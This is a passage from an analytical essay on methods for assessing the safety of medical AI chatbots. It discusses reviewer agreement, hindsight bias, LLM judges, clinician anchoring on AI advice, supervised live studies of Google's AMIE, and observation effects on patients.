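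To measure agreement, researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two reviewers each call 90% of visits safe and 10% dangerous, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the visits. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. So when most visits are safe, agreement on nine in ten can be fairly unimpressive.

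The mean kappa at Cedars-Sinai was 0.756, which is high for judgments of this kind, but Zeltzer and colleagues calculated it from the final scores. Two experienced doctors first scored each visit separately. If they differed by more than one level on either the AI or the physician, a third reviewed the visit and all three met to discuss it. Each then recorded a final score, without having to reach consensus. These discussions took place in more than half of the visits where the AI and the physician differed (114 of 199), but in only two of the 85 where the two agreed. Discussion brings the members of a group closer to each other, but does much less to bring them closer to another group that discusses the same records, so a kappa from the scores before discussion would have been more useful.

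Clinicians may find it especially hard to agree on safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians rated answers that health workers had written with and without help from an LLM. They agreed less on safety (0.44 to 0.50) than on the other qualities they rated. The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much precautionary language they expect.

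Hospitals' decades of experience with chart review give similar grounds for caution about scoring a chatbot's advice, which also requires judging how well a patient was managed. *Peer review of the quality of care* reports that reviewers agreed more about how patients had fared than about how well clinicians had managed them. No measure of management had a reliability above 0.40. Some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and physicians and nurse practitioners applied different standards.

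Reviewers have even more trouble deciding whether better care would have prevented a harm. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that when a hospital committee reread the records of patients who had died, it was fairly consistent about whether an adverse event had occurred but much less consistent about whether it was preventable. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, physicians rated the preventability of 480 deaths, four times each. The reliability of a single reviewer was only 0.14, although averaging the four ratings improved it considerably. Hospital deaths are harder to judge than a short chat about a sore throat, because many of these patients were very ill and might have died anyway. But researchers who claim that a chatbot caused an injury must also determine what would have happened otherwise.

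Unreliable reviewers can make a rare harm look more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 visits involve dangerous advice. Reviewers catch 15 of these, but they also wrongly flag 3% of the 980 safe visits, which is about 29. They report 44 dangerous visits, or 4.4%, more than twice the true rate, and about two-thirds of the visits they flag were safe. Rates as low as those at Cedars-Sinai are sensitive to errors of this size. If reviewers are equally strict with the AI and the physician, their errors distort the comparison between the two less than they distort either rate, but reviewers who can see which advice came from the AI may not be equally strict.

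### Knowing how the case ended

A reviewer who knows that the patient died will probably judge the advice more harshly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the same care substandard when the injury was permanent.

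Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, found the same tendency among 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to read that a patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% of doctors rated the care adequate after a good outcome and 84% without outcome information, but only 44% after a bad outcome. Doctors who knew of the bad outcome put its initial likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those who knew nothing about the outcome. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* calls this hindsight bias and notes that anyone who decides afterwards whether a diagnosis was an error is subject to it.

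Plaum and colleagues included one example of excellent care, a patient with a headache, and in that case the outcome made no difference. The bias seems to matter most when the care is open to criticism, as the chatbot advice that adjudicators disagree about is likely to be.

Researchers can limit hindsight bias by splitting the review in two. Adjudicators first score the advice from a record that stops at the moment the AI gave it. After locking in those scores, they see what happened to the patient and judge whether the advice contributed. The Cedars-Sinai study by Zeltzer and colleagues largely avoided this bias because it had no follow-up, so nobody could mark down a decision because the patient later became very ill. Researchers who add follow-up to gain evidence about actual harm have to guard against the bias.

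### When agreement stands in for safety

Hayat and colleagues used a cheaper method in the Doctronic study to review 500 consecutive urgent care visits from the first week of March 2025. For each visit, the AI wrote a note, and so did the clinician who then saw the patient by video. GPT-4, an LLM, compared the two notes, using the clinician's as the reference. By its assessment, the main diagnoses matched in 405 visits (81%), at least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched in 95.4%, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

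These figures are much higher than the 56.8% concordance at Cedars-Sinai, but the Doctronic study had much looser rules for a match. At Cedars-Sinai, a different dose was enough to make a visit non-concordant. The Doctronic study's instructions to the LLM, published in full, count ibuprofen and naproxen as a match. If the general approach is similar, they also allow a match when one plan is a single sentence and the other is long, or when only one plan orders a test before treatment.

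Some of this leniency is sensible, because two good doctors may choose different painkillers. But the instructions also give "leg swelling" and "deep vein thrombosis" as an example of consistent diagnoses. Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. If the clinician suspected a clot and the AI recorded only a swollen leg, the rule would count this as agreement, even though it might be the kind of miss a safety study is meant to find.

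Hayat and colleagues used treatment plans as their main safety outcome and report that the LLM judged 496 pairs to be compatible and in line with guidelines. But the LLM was instructed only to judge whether the plans were consistent with each other, not to check either plan against a guideline or assess its safety. Two plans that both failed to account for a drug allergy could therefore pass. The same LLM also rated the overall similarity of each pair of notes from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1, which is in the range defined in the instructions as moderate differences.

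A physician then read the pairs whose main diagnoses did not match. The paper reports 97 of these reviews, but if 405 of 500 pairs matched, there should have been only 95, and the paper does not explain the difference. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine, could not decide in 17, and judged the diagnoses in the remaining 36 to be the same. In one of those 36, the clinician had written "viral infection" and the AI had written "viral pharyngitis" (a viral sore throat).

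Those 36 corrections would raise the match rate from 81% to about 88%. But the physician did not review the 405 apparent matches, so the review could only raise the rate. People had checked some randomly selected pairs while the researchers were developing the instructions, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the LLM. The researchers could have estimated the number of false matches by having a physician review a sample of them, as Zeltzer and colleagues did with concordant visits. For example, if a physician had read a random 85 of the 405 matches and found four that were false, the estimated total would have been about 19.

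The physician found no potentially harmful error by the AI in any of the mismatched pairs. This is somewhat reassuring about those visits, but the finding depends on the judgment of one unblinded reviewer.

### Using an LLM as the judge

An LLM can compare 500 pairs of notes in a fraction of the time doctors would need, and it applies the same instructions to every pair, but its judgments may differ from theirs. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) tested four versions of an AI system for patients who had left hospital, using both LLM judges and physicians who did not know the source of each answer. The LLMs and the physicians ranked the versions differently. The physicians scored all four versions higher than answers written by other physicians, mainly because the AI's answers were more complete. The difference in accuracy was smaller, and several individual AI answers were less accurate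 than the physicians' answers. A judge that gives one overall score may therefore score a long note highly for its length and miss an error in it.

Researchers can still use LLMs to decide which records doctors should read. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM identifies where each treatment falls in a patient's treatment sequence. The system uses physicians' judgments of similar cases to estimate how reliable each answer is, then sends physicians the answers it rates least reliable. In a simulation, reducing the remaining error to 5% took 46% less review than choosing records at random, and 28% less than relying on the LLM's own stated confidence. Treatment sequences are easier to check than judgments about danger, so safety studies may not see the same savings.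 A safety study that used this approach should still include some randomly chosen records, because the system could rate wrong answers as reliable.

### How a shared error disappears

The clinicians in the Doctronic study received the AI's notes before they saw the patients, a separate problem that better judging would not solve. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have drawn the clinicians towards the AI's view.

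Examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the AI affected at least what the clinicians wrote. For a 66-year-old woman with a fungal infection of the mouth, the clinician's prescription repeats the AI's almost word for word, but changes "7-14 days" to 14 days. Another clinician discovered that a patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, which the AI's note does not mention, and changed the main diagnosis from a viral infection to strep. But this clinician's plan begins, "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient," which presumably means the AI's plan. The LLM counted the two plans as concordant. The advice may have been good in both cases, but a clinician who adopts the AI's plan has not independently confirmed it.

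Suppose a study reviews only the visits where the AI and the clinician disagree, and the AI gives dangerous advice in 50 of 1,000 visits. If clinicians have not seen the AI's notes, they make the same mistake in five of these visits, and the other 45 appear as disagreements that a reviewer can find. If they read the notes first and follow the dangerous advice in 25 of the 50, only 25 disagreements remain. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but it looks safer when clinicians trust it more, because reviewers can find fewer of its errors and concordance is two percentage points higher.

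*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The large sample makes this percentage very precise, but it does not remove the bias that arises because clinicians could see the list. The reviewers therefore treat the figure as concordance, not as an unbiased measure of accuracy.

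Hayat and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of limitations, writing that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". But Doctronic's own announcement, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, states that the AI can diagnose and treat patients "with accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians".

The best protection is to record the clinician's opinion before the AI's advice appears. A recent study from Kenya came close to this, although its LLM advised clinicians rather than patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 primary care clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians entered their notes and could then press a button to get comments from GPT-4o. Since the records contained notes from before and after the advice,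 physicians on the review panel could judge which advice the clinician had used.

The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. The clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42. A study comparing only the final notes with the AI's advice would probably have counted many of these 67 visits as agreement. The panel also judged 99% of the LLM's responses to be in line with local guidelines, so a response can follow the guidelines overall and still contain potentially harmful advice.

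The same records showed some benefit. The clinicians' first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits, and the panel judged that the LLM had helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome. Neither American study could report as much, but 67 patients are too few to show that such advice rarely injures anyone.

### The case for starting with records

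Despite these weaknesses, a retrospective review is often the right study to do first. It is quick, since one week of visits was enough for the Doctronic study and about a month for the Cedars-Sinai study. It covers ordinary visits without changing how anyone behaves, and reading a record exposes no patient to a new treatment. The ethics board at Cedars-Sinai let the researchers proceed without asking patients for consent, so the sample did not depend on who was willing to take part.

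Potential harm was common enough in these reviews to be detected in a few hundred or a couple of thousand records, and developers can use the adjudicators' comments to decide what to fix. At Cedars-Sinai, for example, the software needed a better way to handle patients who later changed their account. A clinic that already uses such a system has little reason not to read a random sample of its own records.

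A clinic can review only visits in which it has already let the AI take part. The review adds no risk to patients because they already took any risk during the visit. When a system is new and nobody knows how often it gives dangerous advice, researchers need a way to catch that advice before patients act on it.

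## Running a supervised study with live patients

The surest way to catch dangerous advice before a patient acts on it is to have a doctor watch every conversation. Brodeur and colleagues did this with AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, from April to November 2025. Their results first appeared as a preprint, which Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam presented on Google's research blog in March 2026. The Lancet published the study in October, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Both versions have the same main findings, but they differ on one of the study's most useful numbers, which is how many times a doctor corrected AMIE or added to what it had told a patient.

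### From consent to chart review

The study's registered main outcomes were the number and type of conversations that supervisors ended, the quality of the dialogue, and the experiences of patients and doctors. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy and the quality of its treatment plans were secondary outcomes. The hospital's ethics committee approved the protocol, and every patient signed a consent form after receiving a sheet that set out the risks and explained that refusing would not affect their care.

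The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, who had appointments with five attending physicians. They then paused recruitment, as the protocol required, while hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. The researchers resumed without making changes. A pause this early can show that the screen-sharing keeps failing or that a supervisor is unsure when to step in, but it reveals little about rare harm. After ten conversations without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the equation for the upper bound.

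A larger study needs further pauses, preferably triggered by events. Suppose researchers would accept stops in 1% of conversations and decide to pause the study if two occur among the first 20. This rule would pause the study needlessly less than 2% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and would pause it about 61% of the time if the true rate is 10%. Pausing after a single stop would raise the second figure to 88%, but it would also raise the chance of a needless pause to 18%. For a new system, the extra needless pauses seem worth accepting, because reading the transcripts during a pause takes only a few days.

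Each patient chatted with AMIE on a laptop or desktop computer and shared the screen over a video call with one of seven supervisors. The supervisors were internists at the hospital who had trained in the safety rules, and they kept their cameras and microphones off while the patient typed. AMIE asked about the main complaint, then chose follow-up questions based on its working diagnoses and the information still missing. It summarised the information it had gathered so that the patient could correct it. It listed possible diagnoses only after this summary, in tentative wording and with disclaimers. If patients asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss with their doctor.

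The supervisor had to interrupt under any of four conditions:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient became significantly distressed by the exchange with the AI.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer questions and correct any errors. The supervisor then filled in a short survey on whether there had been a safety interruption and, if so, what type. Within five days the patient saw a doctor, who was never the supervisor. The clinic sent this doctor the transcript and a summary beforehand, but doctors said in 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned that they had not had a chance to read them. The chart review took place eight weeks after the visit.

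### Three remarks or six

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but the preprint describes three occasions on which a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One supervisor asked more about the symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. On the third occasion, a supervisor corrected the date of an operation that AMIE had described as upcoming but the patient had already had.

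Press reports of the Lancet version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and that five others needed added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians "corrected or added to" up to six chats, with one made-up statement.

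These figures fit together if the six are the one hallucination plus the five additions. The words "as many as" would then allow for a conversation that had both. The hallucination is probably the wrong date, the only false statement described in the preprint. That leaves five additions in the journal version and two in the preprint. The most likely explanation is that the researchers later counted smaller additions, perhaps from the debriefs, but neither press report explains the change. All seven supervisors recorded stops in the same way because they answered a survey question about safety interruptions. If smaller corrections had no fixed definition, the researchers could easily have found more when they reread the notes.

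The higher figure is better to use because it is more recent and seems to include more kinds of help. Six of 98 conversations is about 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Some of the additions may have been trivial, since a doctor already on the call might add advice even after a good conversation. But two of the three remarks described in the preprint concerned emergencies, even though clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. Researchers planning a similar study should define corrections in advance, grade them by severity and report them alongside the stops. With a few hundred conversations, they could estimate the rate of corrections reasonably well, even though there might still be no stops.

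### What a safety stop counts

A safety stop happens only if AMIE says something dangerous or leaves out something important, and the supervisor notices and decides the problem is too serious to leave until the debrief. Having a debrief therefore lowers the number of stops without making the AI any safer. For example, if AMIE tells a patient that a rash is harmless and the supervisor disagrees, it is usually sensible to wait a few minutes and correct this in the debrief, and the conversation is then recorded as having no stop.

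The four criteria also cover different kinds of events. A chat counts as stopped if the patient gets bored and asks to leave, but not if the supervisor waits until the end to correct a wrong statement. Brodeur and colleagues left room for judgment so that many kinds of problem could qualify. This makes supervisors less likely to ignore a danger that nobody thought to list, but two supervisors might act differently in the same conversation. Since only one supervisor watched each chat, the study cannot show how often they would have differed. Researchers could estimate this with little extra work by asking a second doctor to read a sample of transcripts, one message at a time, and mark where they would have interrupted.

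Some errors could not have prompted the supervisor to stop the chat because nobody could have recognised them at the time. In ten of the 98 cases analysed, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include the diagnosis later reached by chart review, or anything very close to it. The supervisor saw a plausible list and had no test results to compare it with.

Omissions are also easy to miss during a conversation. Three physicians later rated the quality of each conversation, and the researchers used the median rating. By that rating, AMIE took a poor past medical history in two conversations, a poor medication history in one and a poor family history in four. None of these led to a stop. Failing to record a drug the patient takes matters little when the chat ends with a list of diagnoses to discuss with a doctor, but it could matter a lot if the same software also prescribed.

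These later ratings could also miss errors. No conversation was rated neutral or worse for how accurately AMIE had explained clinical information, although in at least one a supervisor had to correct a false statement. The error, a wrong surgery date, may not have counted as an explanation of clinical information. Taking the median of three physicians' ratings also hides an error that only one of them notices. The median is a reasonable measure of quality, but researchers assessing safety should also report the worst rating, because one careful physician may be right when two hurried ones are wrong.

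After one visit, a doctor rated the chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and this had made the patient anxious, Hits Radio reports. This became known only because the researchers had planned to ask the doctors. AMIE may not have made a mistake, since a good doctor sometimes has to mention cancer too. The stop criteria covered significant distress, but the patient may have hidden it on the call or begun to worry only afterwards. The harm was mild but real, and the researchers could easily have missed other cases because only 44 questionnaires came from doctors who had read the transcript. These doctors rated the chat as harmless in 30 cases and neutral in 13. The chats with the other 54 patients have no such rating.

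So zero stops means that in 100 conversations, seven trained doctors saw nothing that they felt could not wait. This is useful to know, but it supports an upper bound of 3% only for events that supervisors would stop a chat for. The error rate was clearly higher than zero.

### Scoring the diagnoses

AMIE's first suggestion matched the reference diagnosis in 55 of the 98 cases (56%). The reference diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and somewhere in its list in 88 (90%). These counts include near misses. In eight of the 88 cases, the two doctors who scored the lists judged that AMIE had suggested something very close to the reference diagnosis but not the exact one.

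For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the reference diagnosis. Many problems that bring people to an urgent appointment clear up without treatment, so the chart often contains only the doctor's impression and no later evidence against it. The doctor had often formed that impression after reading AMIE's list. Doctors who had read the transcript reported in 25 of 44 questionnaires that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit. The three internists who settled the reference diagnoses did not see AMIE's output, but they relied on notes by doctors who had seen it.

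Showing doctors AMIE's list of diagnoses could raise its score by influencing what they write in the chart. For example, if a patient has a cough and AMIE suggests postnasal drip, the doctor might read this and agree. Nobody orders a test, and the cough goes away. The internists then find postnasal drip in the chart and accept it, so AMIE's diagnosis is marked correct. If the doctor had not seen the list, he or she might have written "viral bronchitis", and AMIE's diagnosis might have been marked wrong on the same facts. If seeing the list changed the result from wrong to correct in ten of the 52 untested cases, AMIE's score without that influence would have been 78 of 98, or 80% instead of 90%.

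AMIE tended to score higher in cases where no test had confirmed the diagnosis, though the difference was not statistically significant. This could be because the list influenced the doctors or because illnesses that need no tests are easier to diagnose, and the study can't show which.

Counting only the 46 diagnoses that a test had confirmed would help, but a doctor who has read a list of possible diseases may order tests for those diseases, and a condition missing from the list could go untested. The 16 visits in which the doctor had not read the transcript don't provide a clean comparison either, because any diagnosis made after the patient has seen the AI's is not fully independent of it. The patients in this study had seen the list, and were shown it so that they would raise it with the doctor.

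Recording the doctor's own opinion first, as in a record review, would only reduce the problem. To remove it, researchers would have to withhold the AI's opinion from both patient and doctor, as Brodeur and colleagues did with the treatment plans.

### Plans that went into a file

The withheld plans covered tests, treatment and follow-up, and the researchers later compared them with the doctors' plans. Running the AI silently in this way lets it do the whole task for a real patient, with the gaps and oddities of a real history, at no risk to that patient.

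Silent logging also gives a more accurate count of bad advice than live use can. When advice goes to patients, a supervisor has to intervene at the first sign of danger, so nobody learns what the AI would have recommended next. A logged plan is complete, and the doctor is less likely to have copied from it. In Boston, the AI's plan and the doctor's were only partly separate, because some patients had asked AMIE for next steps, and the doctor received a transcript that included them.

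Eight physicians, three per case, rated the plans without being told which were AMIE's. The table shows the median of each case's three ratings for the 98 patients. "Favourable" combines the top two points of a five-point scale.

| Quality of the plan | AMIE: unfavourable | AMIE: neutral | AMIE: favourable | Doctors: unfavourable | Doctors: neutral | Doctors: favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
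| Safety | 2 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 5 | 93 |
| Appropriateness | 4 | 13 | 81 | 0 | 6 | 92 |
| Practicality | 2 | 4 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 4 | 11 | 83 | 0 | 3 | 95 |

When the raters compared the two plans side by side, they judged them equal in 47 cases, preferred the doctor's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25. On the separate scores, the doctors' plans did significantly better on practicality and cost-effectiveness. Brodeur and colleagues report no significant difference in appropriateness (P = 0.1) or safety (P = 1.0).

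The P value of 1.0 for safety probably comes from a correction for multiple tests, and it does not prove that the plans were equally safe. The researchers compared five qualities, so they multiplied each P value by five and capped the result at 1. Any original value of 0.2 or more would therefore have become 1.0, and the 0.1 for appropriateness would have been about 0.02 before the correction. The correction is standard and reduces false positives, but it also makes real differences easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety study. It would help to see the uncorrected values too.

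Two of the 98 ratings were unfavourable (2%, 95% interval about 0.2% to 7%). No plan received the lowest score, defined as likely to cause avoidable harm. But because each rating is the middle one of three physicians' ratings, a plan that one physician thought unsafe and two thought fine is not counted as unfavourable.

The raters also never read the original plans from AMIE or the doctors. To hide the source, the researchers had an LLM rewrite every plan in the same format, with exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps of ten to 20 words each. The Cedars-Sinai study took no such precaution. But when the team checked 30 cases, rewriting had added clinically significant information to AMIE's output in one case and changed it in two, while the doctors' output was unaltered in all 30. That error rate of up to one in ten for AMIE is higher than the 2% that the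 ratings were meant to detect. A rewritten plan might look safer or more dangerous than the original, and readers can't tell from the results which happened more often.

The disguise only partly worked. The raters made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The two sides also had different information. The doctors had examined or at least spoken to the patient, and could read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE had only what the patient typed. This may explain why its plans were less practical and more expensive, because a doctor who can listen to a chest needs fewer scans. The comparison is unfair to AMIE as a test of reasoning, but it is the right one for deciding whether to let AMIE manage patients by itself, because AMIE would then have no examination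 to rely on.

Like other measures of potential harm, these ratings do not show what patients would have done with the plans. Silent logging is therefore a good step before a system gives anyone treatment advice, but researchers still need to follow the patients who later receive that advice.

### What the supervisor changes

The biggest advantage of a supervised live study over a review of old records is that someone can help the patient in time. In the Boston study, a supervisor who wondered whether a patient was having an emergency could ask the patient right away.

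Planning ahead also gave the researchers information that no chart would have contained, such as the doctor's report of the patient who became anxious about cancer. Because each patient had an appointment within five days and a record at the same clinic, the researchers could find out what had happened to the two who missed their visits. The preprint gives no count of emergency visits or hospital admissions among the other 98 patients, although the internists were reading those charts anyway. Recording such events would have added little work and provided direct evidence about harm.

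The results apply only to AMIE with a doctor monitoring the conversation, and patients knew that the doctor was there, which may have changed what they typed. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study "cannot tell us how safe or effective this approach would be" without such oversight. The researchers seem to agree. In the Lancet version, they state that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", whereas in the preprint they wrote that the study "establishes" that such conversations before urgent visits are safe and feasible. The Lancet wording fits the evidence much better.

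Supervision was also a burden. About 7% of the patients who began could not finish because of device problems, and supervisors said that many others needed help with logging in, microphones and permission to share the screen. Once a chat began, the supervisors mostly watched. The five supervisors interviewed, out of seven, praised AMIE's questions but worried about urgent cases, about the chatbot feeding health anxiety, and about doctors fixing on its first suggestion. These worries were hypothetical, because they had not seen a serious failure. Staying alert in such a job for months is hard, so a longer study should test its supervisors occasionally, for example with an actor and a scripted error.

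### Supervising without watching every word

Watching every conversation live soon takes up a lot of a doctor's time. If a chat and its debrief take half an hour, 100 conversations take 50 hours. The 3,000 conversations needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 event would take 1,500 hours.

Alan Health supervises its chatbot, Mo, in a way that takes less physician time. According to a survey of earlier work by Brodeur and colleagues, a physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. That window lets one physician look after several conversations at once. The ratings also solve one problem with safety stops, because they cover every reply, including the mediocre ones that nobody would interrupt. A study of this kind can therefore report how good the advice was even if nothing alarming happens.

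The weakness is the delay, because once the patient has read a reply, the physician can only send a correction and hope the patient sees it. Fifteen minutes make no difference for a sore throat, but someone with signs of a stroke who has just read that it is probably a migraine may have closed the chat and gone to bed. Rating replies one at a time may also hide omissions, since a chatbot can ask only sensible questions and still never ask the one that mattered. A reviewer should therefore rate the complete conversation as well.

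The team behind Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, monitored all its responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. Brodeur and colleagues note that the studies of Mo and Therabot also found that clinicians rarely had to intervene. The similarity is encouraging, but the rates are hard to compare. Clinicians need more resolve to interrupt a patient mid-chat than to give a reply a low mark, so the same error might count as an intervention in one study but not in another.

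Other developers limit what the AI may do before a clinician takes over. Hippocratic AI's agents handle only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and are designed to hand over to nurses. Google has also tested, in simulations, a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history and gives its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising physician. The patient never sees unreviewed advice, so a delayed review postpones care but doesn't expose the patient to an error. But this protection depends on how carefully the physician reviews the advice, and clinicians can miss harmful advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did when they adopted harmful suggestions from GPT-4o.

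Researchers could also save time by watching only the riskier conversations, if they could identify them. AMIE's own confidence would not have identified them reliably. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal notes from each chat, which included a probability for every diagnosis it was considering. Its confidence tended to rise during the conversation whether or not its first diagnosis turned out to be right. In the conversations that ended with a wrong first diagnosis, the later questions had not improved its accuracy.

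The patient's complaint is probably a better guide to how closely a conversation should be supervised. A study could have a doctor supervise live for chest pain, severe headache or breathlessness, and delay review for complaints that seldom become dangerous within a day. It should also supervise a random selection of the apparently harmless conversations live, because a patient who books an appointment about one thing may want help with another.

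## How being watched changes the result

In the Boston study, a physician watched every patient's chat with AMIE, which could have changed the results in three ways. Patients who know a physician is reading along may write more carefully, withhold more, argue less with the chatbot and rate it higher. Doctors who know researchers will read their notes may prepare and document better than usual. And a supervisor who clears up a misunderstanding may prevent a harm that the study would otherwise have counted.

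The changes in what patients and doctors do are observation effects, meaning that people behave or answer differently because they know someone is studying them. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where some workers produced more in the 1920s and 1930s while managers supervised them intensively for a research programme. The supervisor's corrections are a separate problem because they would lower the count of harm even if every patient and doctor forgot about the study. Researchers could therefore eliminate the observation effect and still underestimate how dangerous the AI is by itself.

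### What the Boston patients knew

The supervisor disappeared from the patient's screen once the chat began, but the patient knew the supervisor was still there. Brodeur and colleagues concede that this may explain some of AMIE's good performance. They think it probably limited "adversarial prompting", and give the example of a patient who presents something found on the internet about their condition, which can make an LLM's advice less safe. A patient at home might paste in a forum post that recommends leftover antibiotics and press the chatbot to agree. Many people would hesitate to do that in front of a physician, so the study may have contained few of the conversations in which a chatbot is most likely to give in to a patient's pressure.

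Brodeur and colleagues also concede that patients may have given inflated ratings in surveys and interviews. Because patients rated AMIE only after the debrief, some may have given it credit for the physician's help. The debrief could also have lowered the ratings if patients had just heard that the chatbot got something wrong. Patients' attitudes to AI improved between the survey before the chat and the one after the debrief, but nobody can tell how much of the change was due to AMIE. Researchers could largely avoid the debrief's influence by asking for ratings before it, except when the supervisor has something urgent to correct.

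The patients' ratings were not all generous, however. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The doubts about confidentiality may matter more for safety than generous ratings do, because patients who have them may withhold information.

### How large the effect is elsewhere in medicine

McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to detect or measure the effect, all but one of them in health research. Twelve of the 19 found a statistically significant effect. In the eight studies of people who were under observation or knew about the research, the pooled odds ratio was 1.21 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.41). If half of a group would do something unobserved, an odds ratio of 1.21 raises that to about 55%. Five randomised trials gave a smaller pooled odds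 ratio of 1.06, which is compatible with no effect. The studies varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect. The size of any effect seems to depend on what people are doing and where.

Studies of hand-washing in hospitals show how much being watched can change behavior. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system to count how often staff cleaned their hands. The rate was about three times as high in hallways where staff could see an auditor as in hallways where they could not, and it rose only after the auditors arrived. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar pattern in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Electronic counters recorded 70.6% compliance while human observers were present and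 40.3% without them, an odds ratio of about 3.6. The comparison is imperfect because the lower figure comes from an upgraded system that ran day and night.

These figures probably apply better to some parts of a chat than to others. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect depends on how many opportunities people have to comply, how rarely they usually do, and how easy it is. Nurses know what an auditor wants to see, and cleaning their hands takes seconds. Being polite or leaving out an embarrassing fact is about as easy for a patient, so I expect observation to change tone and disclosure. Giving a better medical history is harder. A patient who doesn't know that the sudden onset of a headache matters won't mention it just because a physician is watching.

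Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect of being watched on hand-washing lasted only a limited time. Hospital staff have weeks to get used to an auditor, but the Boston patients had one supervised chat each, so any effect had less time to wear off. But their supervisor was out of sight, and Srigley and colleagues found the effect only where staff could see the auditor. All of these studies measured behaviour, not honesty or satisfaction, so researchers can't use their figures to adjust the results of a chatbot study.

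### What people tell a chatbot when a human may be listening

The closest experiment is by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*. They recruited 239 adults to talk to an animated on-screen interviewer that asked about topics such as sleep and mood. They told some participants, chosen at random, that a computer ran the interviewer, and told the others that a person in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person really was operating it.

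Participants who believed that a person was there reported more fear of being judged (an average score of 18.6, against 16.5) and scored higher on a measure of how much they tried to make a good impression (59.8, against 56.3). Both differences were a little over a third of a standard deviation. Whether a person was actually controlling the system made no difference to either score. One participant complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

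This supports the worry about the Boston patients, with some reservations. Gratch and colleagues asked people how they had felt and did not measure what they disclosed. They also excluded participants who did not believe what they had been told, which weakens the random assignment. A hidden person who runs the conversation is also more intrusive than a physician who only watches it. Contrary to what Brodeur and colleagues suspect, participants who believed that a person was present rated the system slightly lower, at 68.5 against 72.5, although the difference was not quite significant. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the interviewer may have seemed more impressive when people thought it was automatic.

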